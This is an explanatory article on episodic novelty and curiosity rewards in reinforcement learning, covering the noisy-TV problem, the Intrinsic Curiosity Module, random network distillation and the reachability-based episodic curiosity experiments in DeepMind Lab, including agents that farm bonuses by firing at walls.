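# Episodic Novelty Rewards and Self-Induced Distraction in Reinforcement Learning

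## Curiosity rewards, the television problem and memory within an episode

An episodic novelty reward is an extra reward that a reinforcement learning algorithm gives its agent for reaching a state unlike those the agent has already met during its current attempt at the task. Researchers use these rewards to make agents explore when the task itself offers little guidance. Agents sometimes find ways to collect the reward without exploring. The standard example is an agent that is in a maze and holds the remote control of a television.

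In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation of its environment, such as a camera image, takes an action and gets a number called the reward. Its policy assigns a probability to each action in each situation. An episode is one attempt, from a starting position until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time. Over many episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards in an episode, usually discounting later rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1 for each step of delay.

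This works well when rewards are dense, arriving after almost every action, but badly when they are sparse. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) gives the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* as the typical sparse case, because the player scores only on finding an object or an exit, after a long run of correct moves. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) uses a nine-room maze that gives a reward of 1 for finding a vest and 0 for everything else. From the farthest room, even a player who knows the way needs about 350 steps to reach the vest. An agent that starts out acting at random will almost never get there, and until it does it has nothing to learn from.

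The usual remedy is a bonus, also called an intrinsic reward. The algorithm trains the agent on r + α·b, where r is the task reward, b is a bonus for novelty and α is a weight the experimenter picks. Experimenters still judge the agent on r alone. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in another nine-room maze. No agent trained on the task reward alone ever found the goal, but agents that also received a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

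### Why a random television pays for ever

Pathak and colleagues built the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which gives the agent a bonus for prediction errors. An encoder network turns each observation into an embedding, a vector of numbers (288 in the maze experiments) that represents the image. An inverse dynamics model takes the embeddings of two successive observations and predicts which action led from one to the other. Training the encoder on this task makes it keep information about whatever the agent's actions affect, and nothing in the task encourages it to keep anything else. A forward model then predicts the next embedding from the current embedding and the chosen action, and the bonus is the squared distance between the predicted and actual embeddings. As the forward model improves in familiar places, the bonus there shrinks, so the agent gets more reward by moving on.

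The encoder is meant to filter out noise. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. Their movements are too hard to predict individually, so an agent rewarded for errors in predicting raw pixels would keep receiving reward for watching a tree. The encoder can ignore the leaves because the agent's actions don't affect them. For the same reason, it can ignore a television that shows static whatever the agent does.

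This protection fails when the agent has a remote control. Pressing the button is then one of the agent's actions, and the inverse dynamics model can recognise a press from the change of picture. Training therefore favours an encoder that retains the picture, but the forward model cannot predict which picture will come next.

More training does not help either. Burda and colleagues point out that if the bonus is the negative logarithm of the probability the forward model gave to the outcome, even a perfect model leaves an average bonus equal to the entropy of the transition. For 30 equally likely channels, that is ln 30, or about 3.4 per press, and it never falls. A corridor that the model has fully learned gives no bonus. If the bonus is squared error instead, its average for the channels never falls below the variance of their embeddings.

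This is the noisy TV problem. Burda and colleagues had not seen it in their video-game experiments, and they added a television and a channel-changing action to their maze to produce it. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently in long enough runs. Burda and colleagues also warned that a poor forward model, or an environment that the agent sees only in part, can cause the same trouble without any real randomness. Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, relayed a more extreme version of the problem, in which the agent switches channels forever. They called it "couch-potato" behaviour when an agent keeps collecting an easy bonus.

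### Lifelong and episodic novelty

A bonus can also reward novelty directly, without predicting the future. The designer must then decide what to compare the agent's current state with to judge whether it is new.

A lifelong bonus compares the current observation with all of the agent's training experience. In a small environment, the algorithm can count visits and give a bonus of 1/√N for a state the agent has visited N times. Images seldom repeat exactly, so *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) proposed RND for them. RND passes each observation through a fixed network with random weights and trains a second network to reproduce the output. The bonus is the second network's error, which tends to be large for observations unlike those in the training data. If a television switches randomly among 30 pictures, the error on them can still shrink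 towards zero, because the fixed network always gives the same output for the same picture. But as training continues, the bonus eventually disappears everywhere else too, which *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists as a serious drawback of RND.

An episodic bonus compares the current state only with earlier states in the same episode. The algorithm keeps an episodic memory, usually a store of embeddings, and empties it when the episode ends. The simplest episodic bonus is 1 the first time a state occurs in an episode and 0 each time it recurs.

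If each press picks one of the 30 channels at random, the agent can receive a first-visit bonus at most 30 times in an episode. On average, it has received about 19 bonuses after 30 presses and 29 after 100, and it needs around 120 presses to see every channel. After that, the television gives no first-visit bonus until the next episode. The prediction-error bonus, by contrast, remains 3.4 for every press.

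The memory is empty when the next episode begins, so the agent earns the first-visit bonus for the same 30 pictures again. With a lifelong count, the bonus shrinks across episodes. After 10,000 episodes with 120 presses in each, every channel has come up about 40,000 times and 1/√N is down to 0.005, while the first-visit bonus still totals 30 per episode. *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) states that its episodic bonus is the same for a state the agent has visited thousands of times as for a completely new one, provided that the two are equally novel within the current episode.

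The episodic bonus is designed to renew each episode. Once a lifelong bonus has faded at some place, it no longer encourages the agent to return, even if the agent could still learn something by exploring from there. For example, a familiar corridor may be the only route to a door the agent has never opened. An episodic bonus keeps rewarding the agent for walking down that corridor, once per episode.

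The other reason is that many environments change between episodes. Researchers call these contextual environments, and the usual example is a maze generated afresh for each attempt. In *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023) compared the two kinds of bonus in MiniHack, a set of tasks built on the dungeon game *NetHack*. Their agents had to cross a series of rooms with deadly lava for walls, and both bonuses were based on counts of the agent's visits to each position on the map. They varied the number of different maps used in training. The figures are average rewards over five runs, and the maximum is about 1.

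| Maps in training | Lifelong bonus | Episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| A new map every episode | 0.00 | 0.87 |

The lifelong bonus collapses because visits to the top-left corner of one map also use up the bonus for the top-left corner of every other map, even though the corners are unrelated.

The choice between an episodic and a lifelong bonus in changing mazes depends on whether what the algorithm counts keeps its meaning from one episode to the next. When Henaff and colleagues counted the game's text messages instead of positions, the lifelong bonus scored 0.99 on endlessly new maps and the episodic one scored 0.59. A message announcing a key, for example, means much the same on every map, so experience of it carries over.

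Resetting the memory each episode also has a drawback. Suppose a fixed maze has several long corridors, only one of which ends in a reward, and an episode leaves time to walk down only one. Every corridor earns the same episodic bonus in every episode, so the bonus gives the agent no reason to leave the corridor it already favours. A lifelong bonus would run out there, and the agent would try another corridor. On a MiniHack task of roughly this shape, Henaff and colleagues measured 0.96 for the lifelong bonus and 0.10 for the episodic bonus, though the episodic results varied widely between runs.

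Because the memory is cleared between episodes, the television can distract the agent anew in every episode. If the agent has seen k of the 30 channels, the next press earns an average bonus of (30 − k)/30. This is never more than the bonus of 1 for a step onto new ground, but until the agent has seen every channel, it is more than the zero bonus for a step across ground already covered in the episode. An agent often has to cross old ground to reach the rest of a maze. It can therefore still farm an episodic bonus, meaning collect it repeatedly without reaching new parts of the environment. The memory limits how much bonus the agent can farm in each episode, but that limit rises with the number of different things the television can show.

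### Two defences that are easy to confuse

Savinov and colleagues at Google Brain, DeepMind and ETH Zürich presented episodic memory as a way to prevent couch-potato behaviour. They gave two arguments for this, which rest on different assumptions.

The Google blog post *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) describes a television with a limited number of channels, each with its own show. After the agent has switched channels for a while, all the shows are in its memory. Their order is still random, but that no longer matters because the method compares the present with the past instead of predicting the future.

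This restates the 30-channel calculation in words, and it holds only if the set of pictures is small enough for the agent to see them all in a fraction of an episode. With 10,000 channels, about 1,650 of the 1,800 presses would bring up something new, and with static, all of them would. The memory also has to be large enough to hold the pictures, and the comparison has to match a returning show to the stored pictures.

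The other argument, from the paper by Savinov and colleagues, is based on distance. Their method measures novelty by reachability, giving a bonus to observations that are more than a set number of steps, k, from everything in memory. The picture after a press is one step from the picture before it, so switching channels earns almost no bonus, even when the agent has never seen the new channel. The number of possible pictures therefore doesn't matter, and static is no worse a distraction than a television with three channels.

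The method depends on a reliable estimate of how many steps separate two observations. The algorithm has no map of the environment, so Savinov and colleagues train a neural network to predict from two images whether they lie within k steps of each other. The network's predictions must also be correct for new images, but nothing visible in a random image indicates how few steps it took to produce.

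The distance argument works when distance means the fewest possible steps, but similar definitions can reverse its conclusion. Any of the 30 channels can come up on the next press, so each is at minimum one step away. Reaching a particular channel, however, takes 30 presses on average, and a particular frame of static will almost never come back. A measure based on average travel time would therefore rate the channels as far away and reward the agent for switching to them.

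The two arguments therefore lead to different predictions. An agent watching a television with 30 channels could earn up to 30 rewards per episode according to the memory argument, but almost none according to the distance argument. The memory argument offers no protection against static, while the distance argument offers full protection if the network estimates distance accurately. The blog post uses the memory argument to explain the television and, a few paragraphs later, the distance argument to explain why agents with the new bonus did not waste time firing at walls.

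### What a bonus does to the best policy

Even a bonus that works as intended changes the problem the agent is solving. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows when an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Each state s has a fixed number Φ(s), its potential, and the agent receives an added reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. Over a whole episode the intermediate terms cancel. If the potential is zero at the end, every policy's total from a given starting state shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Without further assumptions about the environment, any added reward outside this form may make a worse policy optimal.

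Potential-based shaping prevents an agent from gaining extra reward by going round in circles. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) cite the example of a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in small loops, collecting reward indefinitely without reaching the goal. With a potential-based reward, the agent would have lost the reward it gained by approaching the goal when it moved away again.

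Novelty bonuses depend on the agent's history, and nothing later subtracts the bonus an agent received for first looking at a channel. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) state that E3B and NovelD, two widely used bonuses with episodic parts, are not potential-based and that either may alter the optimal policy. Bahrpeyma's (2026) review of methods that adjust rewards during training, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise lists visit counts, ICM and RND as having no guarantee of preserving the optimal policy.

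How much this matters depends largely on the weight α. Suppose an episode lasts 200 steps, and the walk to the goal takes all of them and passes 20 places that the memory counts as new. Without discounting, reaching the goal earns 1 + 20α, while staying at the television earns about 30α from a first-visit bonus. Above α = 0.1, staying at the television earns more, so training rewards the agent for ignoring the goal. With the prediction-error bonus, 200 presses earn 680α, so if the corridors are already fully predictable, the threshold drops to about 0.0015.

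A lifelong bonus shrinks as training goes on, and so does its effect on the policy. An episodic bonus keeps its full strength, so an experimenter who wants the best policy for the task alone has to correct for it. Lowering the bonus weight α is the obvious step, but it also weakens exploration. Forbes and colleagues convert bonuses into a potential-based form, which kept agents from settling on a worse policy in two small grid environments. Badia and colleagues leave the bonus unchanged and train a family of policies with different bonus weights, including one with the weight set to zero.

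## Episodic curiosity and the maze agents that fired at walls

Savinov and colleagues called their reachability bonus episodic curiosity (EC) and tested it mainly in three-dimensional mazes where the agent carried a laser-like gadget. Agents with EC explored the mazes, while agents with the prediction-error bonus ICM learned to fire the gadget at the walls.

### Training a network to recognise what is near

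The neural network that estimates distance, called the reachability network, has two parts. An embedding network turns each image into a vector of 512 numbers. A comparator network takes two of these vectors and estimates the probability that their images lie within k steps of each other. The split saves computation because the algorithm can embed each image once, keep the vector and run only the comparator for later comparisons.

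The training examples come from recordings of an agent moving around. Two images at most k steps apart in a recording form a positive example, and the network learns to output 1 for them. Two images more than γk steps apart form a negative example, with a target of 0. (Here γ sets the size of the gap and is not the discount factor.) The training set leaves out pairs in between, so the network doesn't have to learn from borderline cases.

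The main experiments used k = 5. If γ is also 5, images up to 5 steps apart count as near and images more than 25 steps apart count as far. The mazes run at 15 steps per second, so "near" means at most a third of a second apart and "far" means more than about 1.7 seconds apart.

The positive labels are more reliable than the negative ones. If the recorded agent got from one image to the other in four steps, the two are at most four steps apart. But an agent that wanders for 30 steps may end up beside its starting point, and the pair still gets the label "far". The network therefore learns a rough version of the true distance. *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no label with an estimate of the expected number of steps.

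Savinov and colleagues tried two ways of collecting the recordings. In the offline version, EC, an agent first takes random actions in the mazes for 2.5 million steps, and the network trains on that recording before the policy begins to learn. In the online version, ECO, the network and the policy learn together, and the network trains again every 720,000 steps on images that the current policy collected.

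### From comparisons to a bonus

The episodic memory starts empty. At every step of the episode, the algorithm does the following:

1. It embeds the current image.
2. It runs the comparator on this embedding and each embedding in memory, which gives one score per memory.
3. It takes the 90th percentile of the scores. This number, C, stands for how close the current image is to the memory as a whole.
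4. It gives the agent the bonus b = α(β − C).
5. If b is above a novelty threshold, it adds the current embedding to the memory.

The memory holds 200 embeddings, and when it is full a new one replaces an old one at random.

In the maze experiments, α was 0.03 and β was 0.5. If the current image looks close to the memory, with C = 0.9, the agent receives a small penalty of 0.03 × (0.5 − 0.9) = −0.012. If it looks far away, with C = 0.1, the agent receives a bonus of 0.03 × (0.5 − 0.1) = +0.012. Reaching the goal earned 10, as much as 833 steps at +0.012. An episode lasted 1,800 steps, so even the largest possible bonus, 0.015 at every step, would total only 27, less than the reward for reaching the goal three times.

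The constant β determines whether the agent receives a negative bonus for familiar observations. At β = 0.5 it does, which is harmless if every episode has the same length. But if the agent can end an episode early, for example by falling over, a run of negative bonuses gives it a reason to do so. Savinov and colleagues therefore recommend β = 1 for episodes of variable length, which keeps the bonus between 0 and α.

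The novelty threshold was 0, so the algorithm stored an image only when C was below 0.5. Savinov and colleagues explain that some such filter is necessary because, if the algorithm stored every image, the memory would always contain the image from one step ago. The current image is always reachable from that one, so the agent would never receive a positive bonus. With the filter, the agent has to move away from the images in memory before the algorithm stores another.

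This explanation is exact if C is the highest score in memory, but only partly right if C is the 90th percentile. An agent walking in a straight line has about five stored images within five steps behind it. Once the memory holds more than 50 images, those five make up less than a tenth of it, and the 90th percentile can be low again. The filter would still be useful, because without it the 200 slots would fill up in the first 200 steps.

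### What the 90th percentile lets through

Savinov and colleagues found that the 90th percentile of the scores worked well for C. In theory the highest score is the natural choice, since one nearby memory is enough to show that a place is not new, but they found it too sensitive to the network's mistakes.

Their network classified about 93% of validation pairs correctly. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that it wrongly rates 7% of distant images as near, and that these mistakes are independent. With 200 memories, the chance of no mistakes is 0.93 to the power of 200, or about one in two million, so if C were the highest score, almost every place would look familiar. The 90th percentile in effect ignores the highest tenth of the scores, about 20 out of 200, which is more than the 14 or so false alarms expected from a 7% error rate.

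The formula implies that the same tolerance makes the agent slow to count a place as known, though nobody measured this. C is high only when about a tenth of the memories look reachable from the current image, so a full memory must hold about 20 such images before the agent treats the place as known.

Suppose an agent with a full memory arrives somewhere new and stands still. At each step it receives a positive bonus, and the algorithm stores another copy of the same view. The bonus turns negative only when the memory holds about 20 copies, a tenth of its capacity, which takes a little more than a second. The agent gains little this way, but it could gain more by touring 15 widely separated places in rotation. At most ten such places can each fill a tenth of the memory, so the agent could keep collecting the bonus for places it had already visited several times in the episode.

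Savinov and Lillicrap report a seemingly contrary finding that their bonus penalises an agent for running in circles, because after the first lap the agent sees only what is already in memory. According to their blog post, the bonus depends on the most similar observation in memory, so a second lap would earn nothing on a circle of any size.

Under the 90th percentile, the size of the circle matters. If all the memories are spread evenly along a loop of L steps, a fraction 2k/L of them lie within k steps of the agent, ahead or behind. That fraction is at least a tenth when L is at most 20k, which for k = 5 is 100 steps, or about seven seconds of running. The network's training doesn't cover images between 5 and 25 steps apart, so it may rate those as near too, which would raise the limit to 500 steps. The observation about circles and the inference about the percentile are therefore compatible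 if the circle was short. On a long enough loop, the agent could still earn novelty rewards on its second lap.

An agent can also earn novelty rewards for a while by moving in a short circle, if it starts the circle late in an episode. The memory is then full of images from elsewhere, and the circle counts as known only after its own images have replaced enough of them.

### The maze experiments

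The main tests used DeepMind Lab (DMLab), a simulator that generates first-person mazes. Each two-minute episode had a new layout and new wall textures. Whenever the agent reached the goal, it earned 10 points and continued from another random spot, so it could score several times. Savinov and colleagues trained the agents on hundreds of mazes and tested them on hundreds of others.

All the agents learned with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and differed only in the bonus. One group had no bonus, one had ICM, two had the offline and online versions of episodic curiosity, and one had what Savinov and colleagues call a Grid Oracle. The Grid Oracle divides the map into cells and gives a bonus the first time the agent enters each cell in an episode. It requires the agent's true coordinates, which the other methods do not have, so it serves as a reference for what an episodic bonus could do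 with perfect knowledge of position.

Every agent had 20 million steps of experience, which for offline EC includes the 2.5 million it uses for recordings. The figures are averages over 30 runs.

| Bonus | Sparse | Very Sparse | Sparse + Doors | Coverage without reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain PPO) | 27.0 | 8.6 | 1.5 | 191 |
| ICM | 23.8 | 11.2 | 2.7 | 72 |
| EC (offline) | 26.2 | 24.7 | 8.5 | 475 |
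| ECO (online) | 41.6 | 40.5 | 19.8 | 472 |
| Grid Oracle | 56.7 | 54.3 | 29.4 | 796 |

In the "Sparse" task, the agent sometimes starts in the same room as the goal. Plain PPO did reasonably well on this task, and offline EC did no better. The "Very Sparse" task keeps the start and goal apart, and plain PPO's score dropped to 8.6, which is less than one goal per episode. ICM scored little higher, and many of the two methods' runs overlapped, since both had standard deviations of about 4. Offline EC reached about two and a half goals per episode and ECO about four. Adding doors lengthened the routes and lowered every score, but the methods ranked in the same order.

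For the last column, Savinov and colleagues removed the task reward altogether and measured how many cells the agent visited in an episode. Any agent that has not yet found its first goal is in the same situation. Plain PPO has nothing to learn from without a reward and acts at random, so 191 cells is the coverage of random behaviour. EC and ECO covered about two and a half times as many, or 60% of the Grid Oracle agents' coverage, so even if the 90th percentile left room for farming, these agents did not farm by repeating a small circuit.

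ECO does better than the other version in the goal tasks, evidently because its network is retrained on the policy's own experience. When there is nothing to find, the two versions explore equally widely.

ICM agents covered 72 cells, well under half of what random actions achieve. Their coverage rose briefly early in training and then declined. Savinov and colleagues warn that in a real task, an agent may pass this peak before it finds the first reward.

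Episodic curiosity also slows training, because the comparator runs on up to 200 memories at each step. Training took 1.84 times as long as with plain PPO, compared with 1.09 times for ICM.

### Firing at walls

DMLab agents choose among nine actions. Eight move or turn the agent, and the ninth fires a gadget. Firing is useless in these mazes, but earlier work with DMLab had included it, and Savinov and colleagues kept the standard set of actions. When they watched the trained ICM agents in the harder goal tasks, they found that the agent "learns to entertain itself by firing until it runs out of ammunition". The firing was even more prominent without a task reward.

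ICM's forward model kept making errors about the flash on the wall, and each error earned the agent a bonus, even though these mazes contained no television and the effect of a shot is not random. Savinov and Lillicrap write that predicting what a wall looks like after a shot should be possible in theory, but apparently takes more knowledge of physics than the agent has. Burda and colleagues had warned about this case, in which a weak forward model has the same effect as real randomness. Real randomness still causes the problem in newer tests. In *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), a bonus equal to raw prediction error failed completely in an environment where some cells were unpredictable.

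The EC agents did not develop the habit of firing at walls, because a shot, like a change of channel, leads to a view only one step away. Savinov and colleagues note that their agents could still fire occasionally, since PPO rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions.

If firing were the whole reason for ICM's poor coverage, taking the action away should cure it. Savinov and colleagues ran this control, again without any task reward:

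| Bonus | Coverage with firing | Coverage without firing |
|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 191 | 217 |
| ICM | 72 | 87 |
| EC (offline) | 475 | 492 |
| ECO (online) | 472 | 457 |
| Grid Oracle | 796 | 795 |

Without the gadget, ICM improved only from 72 to 87. The random agents improved from 191 to about 215, as expected, because they had been wasting one action in nine on the gadget (191 × 9/8 ≈ 215). ICM agents therefore still covered only 40% as much ground as random ones.

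Savinov and colleagues suspect from the videos that the agents had found another source of prediction error. An agent close to a wall can change its view more with a single action than one in the middle of a room, and bigger changes are harder to predict. The ICM agents tended to get stuck near walls with varied textures. So removing the gadget led the agents to the next most convenient distraction. A designer who deletes the action behind couch-potato behaviour may only replace one distraction with another.

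That explanation rests on watching videos, and Savinov and colleagues call it a hypothesis. The comparison may also have slightly disadvantaged ICM. They tuned every method on the "Sparse" task, on the grounds that all of them work reasonably well there, which is a fair procedure. But the tuning gave ICM's forward model loss a weight of 0.96 relative to the inverse model's, compared with 0.2 in the ViZDoom experiments. With so little weight on the inverse dynamics model, which trains the encoder, ICM may have filtered out irrelevant detail less well than its designers intended. A better filter would probably not have stopped the firing, since the agent's own actions produce the shots.

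Another way to make firing unattractive is to keep the prediction model but change what the algorithm rewards. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) give the agent a bonus for improvement in the model's predictions. A second network estimates how large the error would have been before the model's latest update, and the bonus is that estimate minus the present error, both on a logarithmic scale. If the model cannot learn what a shot does to a wall, whether because the effect is truly random or because the model is too weak, the two errors are about equal and firing earns no bonus on average. Hou and colleagues still describe robust exploration near a noisy TV as an open problem.

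### A fixed maze, an ant and tasks with plenty of reward

A faulty copy of the method does not explain ICM's failure in DMLab. Savinov and colleagues first tested their version of ICM in ViZDoom, a simulator based on the shooter *Doom*, using the same maze as Pathak and colleagues, where the goal is a vest. It reproduced the published results and reached the goal every time, even from the farthest starting room. EC did the same in less than half the training steps, including those it needed for recordings. Each method was run only three times.

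The ViZDoom agents had no firing action, but the DMLab control suggests this was not the main difference. A more likely explanation is that the ViZDoom maze never changes, so ICM's forward model can eventually learn what every wall looks like. In DMLab, new textures appear in every episode, so some walls are always new to the model.

Savinov and colleagues also tested a simulated four-legged "ant" in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They covered the floor with randomly textured tiles and mounted a camera on the ant. The policy received joint angles and velocities, while the bonus depended only on the camera's images. Episodes ended early if the ant fell or jumped too high, so they set β to 1, which kept the bonus from going negative. A bonus that is never negative rewards the ant just for staying upright, which could explain any success. To test for this, they trained other ants with a constant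 reward of 1 per step. Those ants survived longer than ants acting at random but covered only 1.7 cells, compared with 1.4 for the random ants. Ants with episodic curiosity covered 5.0.

In a second task, the ant earned a point for each widening circle it crossed, starting at a distance of 10. Ants with episodic curiosity scored 6.5 on average, against 0.6 for plain PPO, although their scores varied widely between runs.

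The bonus could also hurt performance where the task already gives plenty of reward. Savinov and colleagues tested this on two DMLab levels. In the first, the agent earns points for collecting keys and opening doors. Plain PPO scored 22.8, ECO 22.9 and offline EC 19.9. In the second, the agent picks up good objects in a room and avoids bad ones. PPO scored 9.41, ECO 9.60 and offline EC 9.53. They conclude that the bonus does not significantly hurt performance. That is right for ECO, but offline EC's score on the first level was about 13% below PPO's, a gap several times the standard deviation of either method.

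The Grid Oracle scored 8.97 on the object-collecting level, the lowest of any method. In the videos, its agents sometimes ran around too much and failed to pick up all the good objects. Their novelty bonus was free of errors but still distracted them from the task, as expected of a reward that changes which policy is best.

### When the network misjudges distance

This method depends entirely on the reachability network, and Savinov and colleagues tested how well it tolerates changes to that network. Some changes made little difference. When they varied k from 2 to 10, coverage without reward stayed between 378 and 475, and scores on "Very Sparse" between 20.8 and 31.1. Even with 100,000 steps of recordings instead of 2.5 million, coverage was 357 and the score was 12.2, both still above plain PPO.

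Other changes were more drastic. One set of experiments trained the network on one DMLab level and used it on another. A second set disabled part of the network.

| Reachability network | Coverage without reward | Very Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the matching level | 475 | 24.7 |
| Embedding left at random weights, comparator trained | 392 | 16.2 |
| Trained on the maze with doors | 376 | 16.2 |
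| Trained on all 30 levels of a standard DMLab set | 348 | 19.3 |
| Trained on the keys-and-doors level | 320 | 18.5 |
| No bonus (plain PPO) | 191 | 8.6 |
| Comparator removed | 48 | 5.8 |
| Trained on the object-collecting level | 43 | 0.8 |

The first five rows are encouraging. Agents using a network trained on a different but similar level still scored about twice as much as plain PPO on "Very Sparse". An embedding network with random weights was good enough as long as the comparator was trained on its output.

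The agents in the last two rows did worse than agents with no bonus. If a broken network produced only noise, the agents should have behaved roughly at random and covered about 191 cells, but they covered about a quarter of that. Training must have taught them to stay where they were, so the bonus probably still varied between views in a way an agent could exploit without travelling. Savinov and colleagues do not describe what these agents did.

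The error rates explain part of the effect of removing the comparator. Savinov and colleagues replaced it with the dot product of the two embeddings, passed through a sigmoid to give a value between 0 and 1. The network's accuracy on validation pairs fell from 93% to 78%. If 22% of distant images look near, a full memory of 200 gives about 44 false alarms. Taking the 90th percentile excludes only about 20 of them, so C would be high almost everywhere, and a new corridor would look as familiar as an old one.

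The dot product may be the source of the errors. Two unrelated places should score close to 0, which requires a strongly negative dot product. But if N vectors all have squared length R², the average dot product between different vectors is at least −R²/(N − 1). Among several hundred places that are all far from one another, most dot products must therefore be close to zero unless the vectors are very long. The sigmoid of zero is 0.5, which with β = 0.5 gives a bonus of zero, so the agent would get no reward for reaching a new place.

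This limit applies only when both images go through the same embedding network. Savinov and colleagues found that using separate weights for the two images brought the accuracy back to 93%, even with the plain dot product. They don't explain why, except to note that a network with separate weights can represent more functions. They wanted the dot product to work because it would be much faster, as a single matrix multiplication could compare the current image with the whole memory.

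The network trained on the object-collecting level failed for a different reason. Its architecture was intact and its training data came from the same simulator, but Savinov and colleagues suggest that the level was too unlike the mazes. It is a single room whose wall textures stay the same, while the mazes have many rooms and new textures each time. An agent in a single room can never go very far, so two images recorded a long time apart may differ mainly in the direction the agent was facing. A network trained on such pairs could learn to mistake turning for travelling a long way. An agent in a maze could then earn the bonus by turning on the spot. This would fit the coverage of 43, but no one has checked whether it happened.

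On "Very Sparse", these agents scored 0.8, or about one goal every twelve episodes. Plain PPO reached roughly ten times as many goals. These agents had the same memory, 90th percentile and bonus formula as the agents that scored 24.7.

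## The same maze agents with random images on the screen

The firing experiments did not test the television problem itself, because the flash of a gadget on a wall is hard to predict but not random. Savinov and colleagues tested that problem in the supplement to their paper by showing the DMLab agents random images on the screen.

### A television in the corner of the view

The television travels with the agent. It fills the lower right quarter of the agent's view and shows random content in one of three ways:

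- In "Image Action", it shows one of 3, 10 or 30 animal pictures from the internet. A special action replaces the picture with a random one from the same set.
- In "Noise", it shows static. Every pixel takes a new random value at every step, whatever the agent does.
- In "Noise Action", the static stays frozen until the agent uses the special action, which brings up a new pattern.

The length of training and the number of runs were the same as in the main maze experiments. On the "Very Sparse" task, the agents scored as follows:

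| Bonus | No television | 3 pictures | 10 pictures | 30 pictures | Noise | Noise Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain PPO) | 8.6 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| ICM | 11.2 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| EC (offline) | 24.7 | 13.8 | 10.2 | 7.4 | 13.4 | 11.3 |
| ECO (online) | 40.5 | 20.5 | 17.8 | 16.8 | 26.0 | 12.5 |
| Grid Oracle | 54.3 | 35.4 | 35.9 | 36.3 | 35.5 | 35.4 |

Savinov and colleagues conclude that their method is "reasonably robust to all sources of stochasticity" and beats the baselines in every setting. The ranking holds, but some margins are thin. Offline EC led plain PPO by 16 points without a television, but by only 1 point with 30 pictures.

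ICM scored below plain PPO in all five television settings, on this task and on the easier "Sparse" one. Its score was about as low when the agent could not control the static (6.0) as when it could (5.7), although ICM's encoder is meant to discard whatever the agent's actions don't affect. The television may not have been the main cause of the low scores, since ICM agents had already learned to fire at walls in the ordinary version of this task.

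### How much of the loss is distraction

A television can lower an agent's score by attracting the agent or by making the maze harder to see. The Grid Oracle helps separate the two effects. Its bonus depends only on the agent's coordinates, so the pictures on the screen can't add to it, but its policy receives the same obstructed images as the other agents' policies.

The Grid Oracle lost about a third of its score in every setting, which attraction to the television cannot explain. Its score also stayed almost the same whatever the television showed and however often the content changed, which suggests that most of the loss came from covering a quarter of the view. Plain PPO, which also has no bonus to distract it, fell from 27.0 to 11.6 or lower on "Sparse". On "Very Sparse", its score was already low without the television.

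ECO kept nearly the same share of its original score as the oracle did under "Noise". On "Very Sparse", ECO kept 64% and the oracle kept 65%. On "Sparse", both kept 68%. Static that the agent could not control therefore seems to have hurt ECO only by making the view harder to interpret.

One reason is that a bonus for new static doesn't favour any action if it arrives at every step regardless of what the agent does. But this can't be the whole explanation, because ECO scored three times as much as plain PPO. If the static had made every frame look new, the bonus would have carried no information about the maze, and the two should have scored about the same. The reachability network must therefore have recognised familiar places despite the static.

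With the button, however, ECO kept only 31% of its original score under "Noise Action", while the oracle did as well as before. With 3, 10 and 30 pictures, ECO kept 51%, 44% and 41%, respectively.

Static that changed by itself damaged ECO the least, and static that changed at the press of a button damaged it the most. Neither of the two arguments for episodic curiosity predicts this. According to the memory argument, protection depends on the television running out of new pictures, so both kinds of static should be dangerous. According to the distance argument, every picture is one step away, so nothing on the screen should matter.

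The comparison has a flaw, however. "Noise Action" requires an extra action, and Savinov and colleagues do not say whether the "Noise" agents had it too. If the "Noise" agents lacked it, the "Noise Action" agents also had to learn to avoid a useless action, which takes time even if the action has no appeal.

Plain PPO has no bonus to attract it to the button, so its results give a rough idea of how much a useless action alone lowers the score. Between "Noise" and "Noise Action", PPO's score fell by 30% on "Very Sparse" and 16% on "Sparse", while ECO's fell by 52% and 33%. If a useless action lowers both methods' scores by the same proportion, it could account for about half of ECO's loss. Offline EC lost 16% and 21%, roughly in line with plain PPO, so its scores show little sign that controllable static is a particular problem for it.

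### How a button can make a place look farther away

Savinov and colleagues do not discuss why ECO did so much worse with the button. The way they train the reachability network suggests the mechanism described below, which no one has tested.

The network learns from pairs of images labelled by how much time passed between them. Under "Noise", the static differs between any two images, whether they are one step apart or a thousand, so it carries no information about elapsed time and the network learns to ignore that corner of the view.

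Under "Noise Action", the same corner does carry information about how far apart in time two images were recorded. A pattern stays on the screen until the agent presses the button, so two images with the same pattern were probably recorded close together. Two images with different patterns have at least one press between them, and a press is more likely when the gap is longer.

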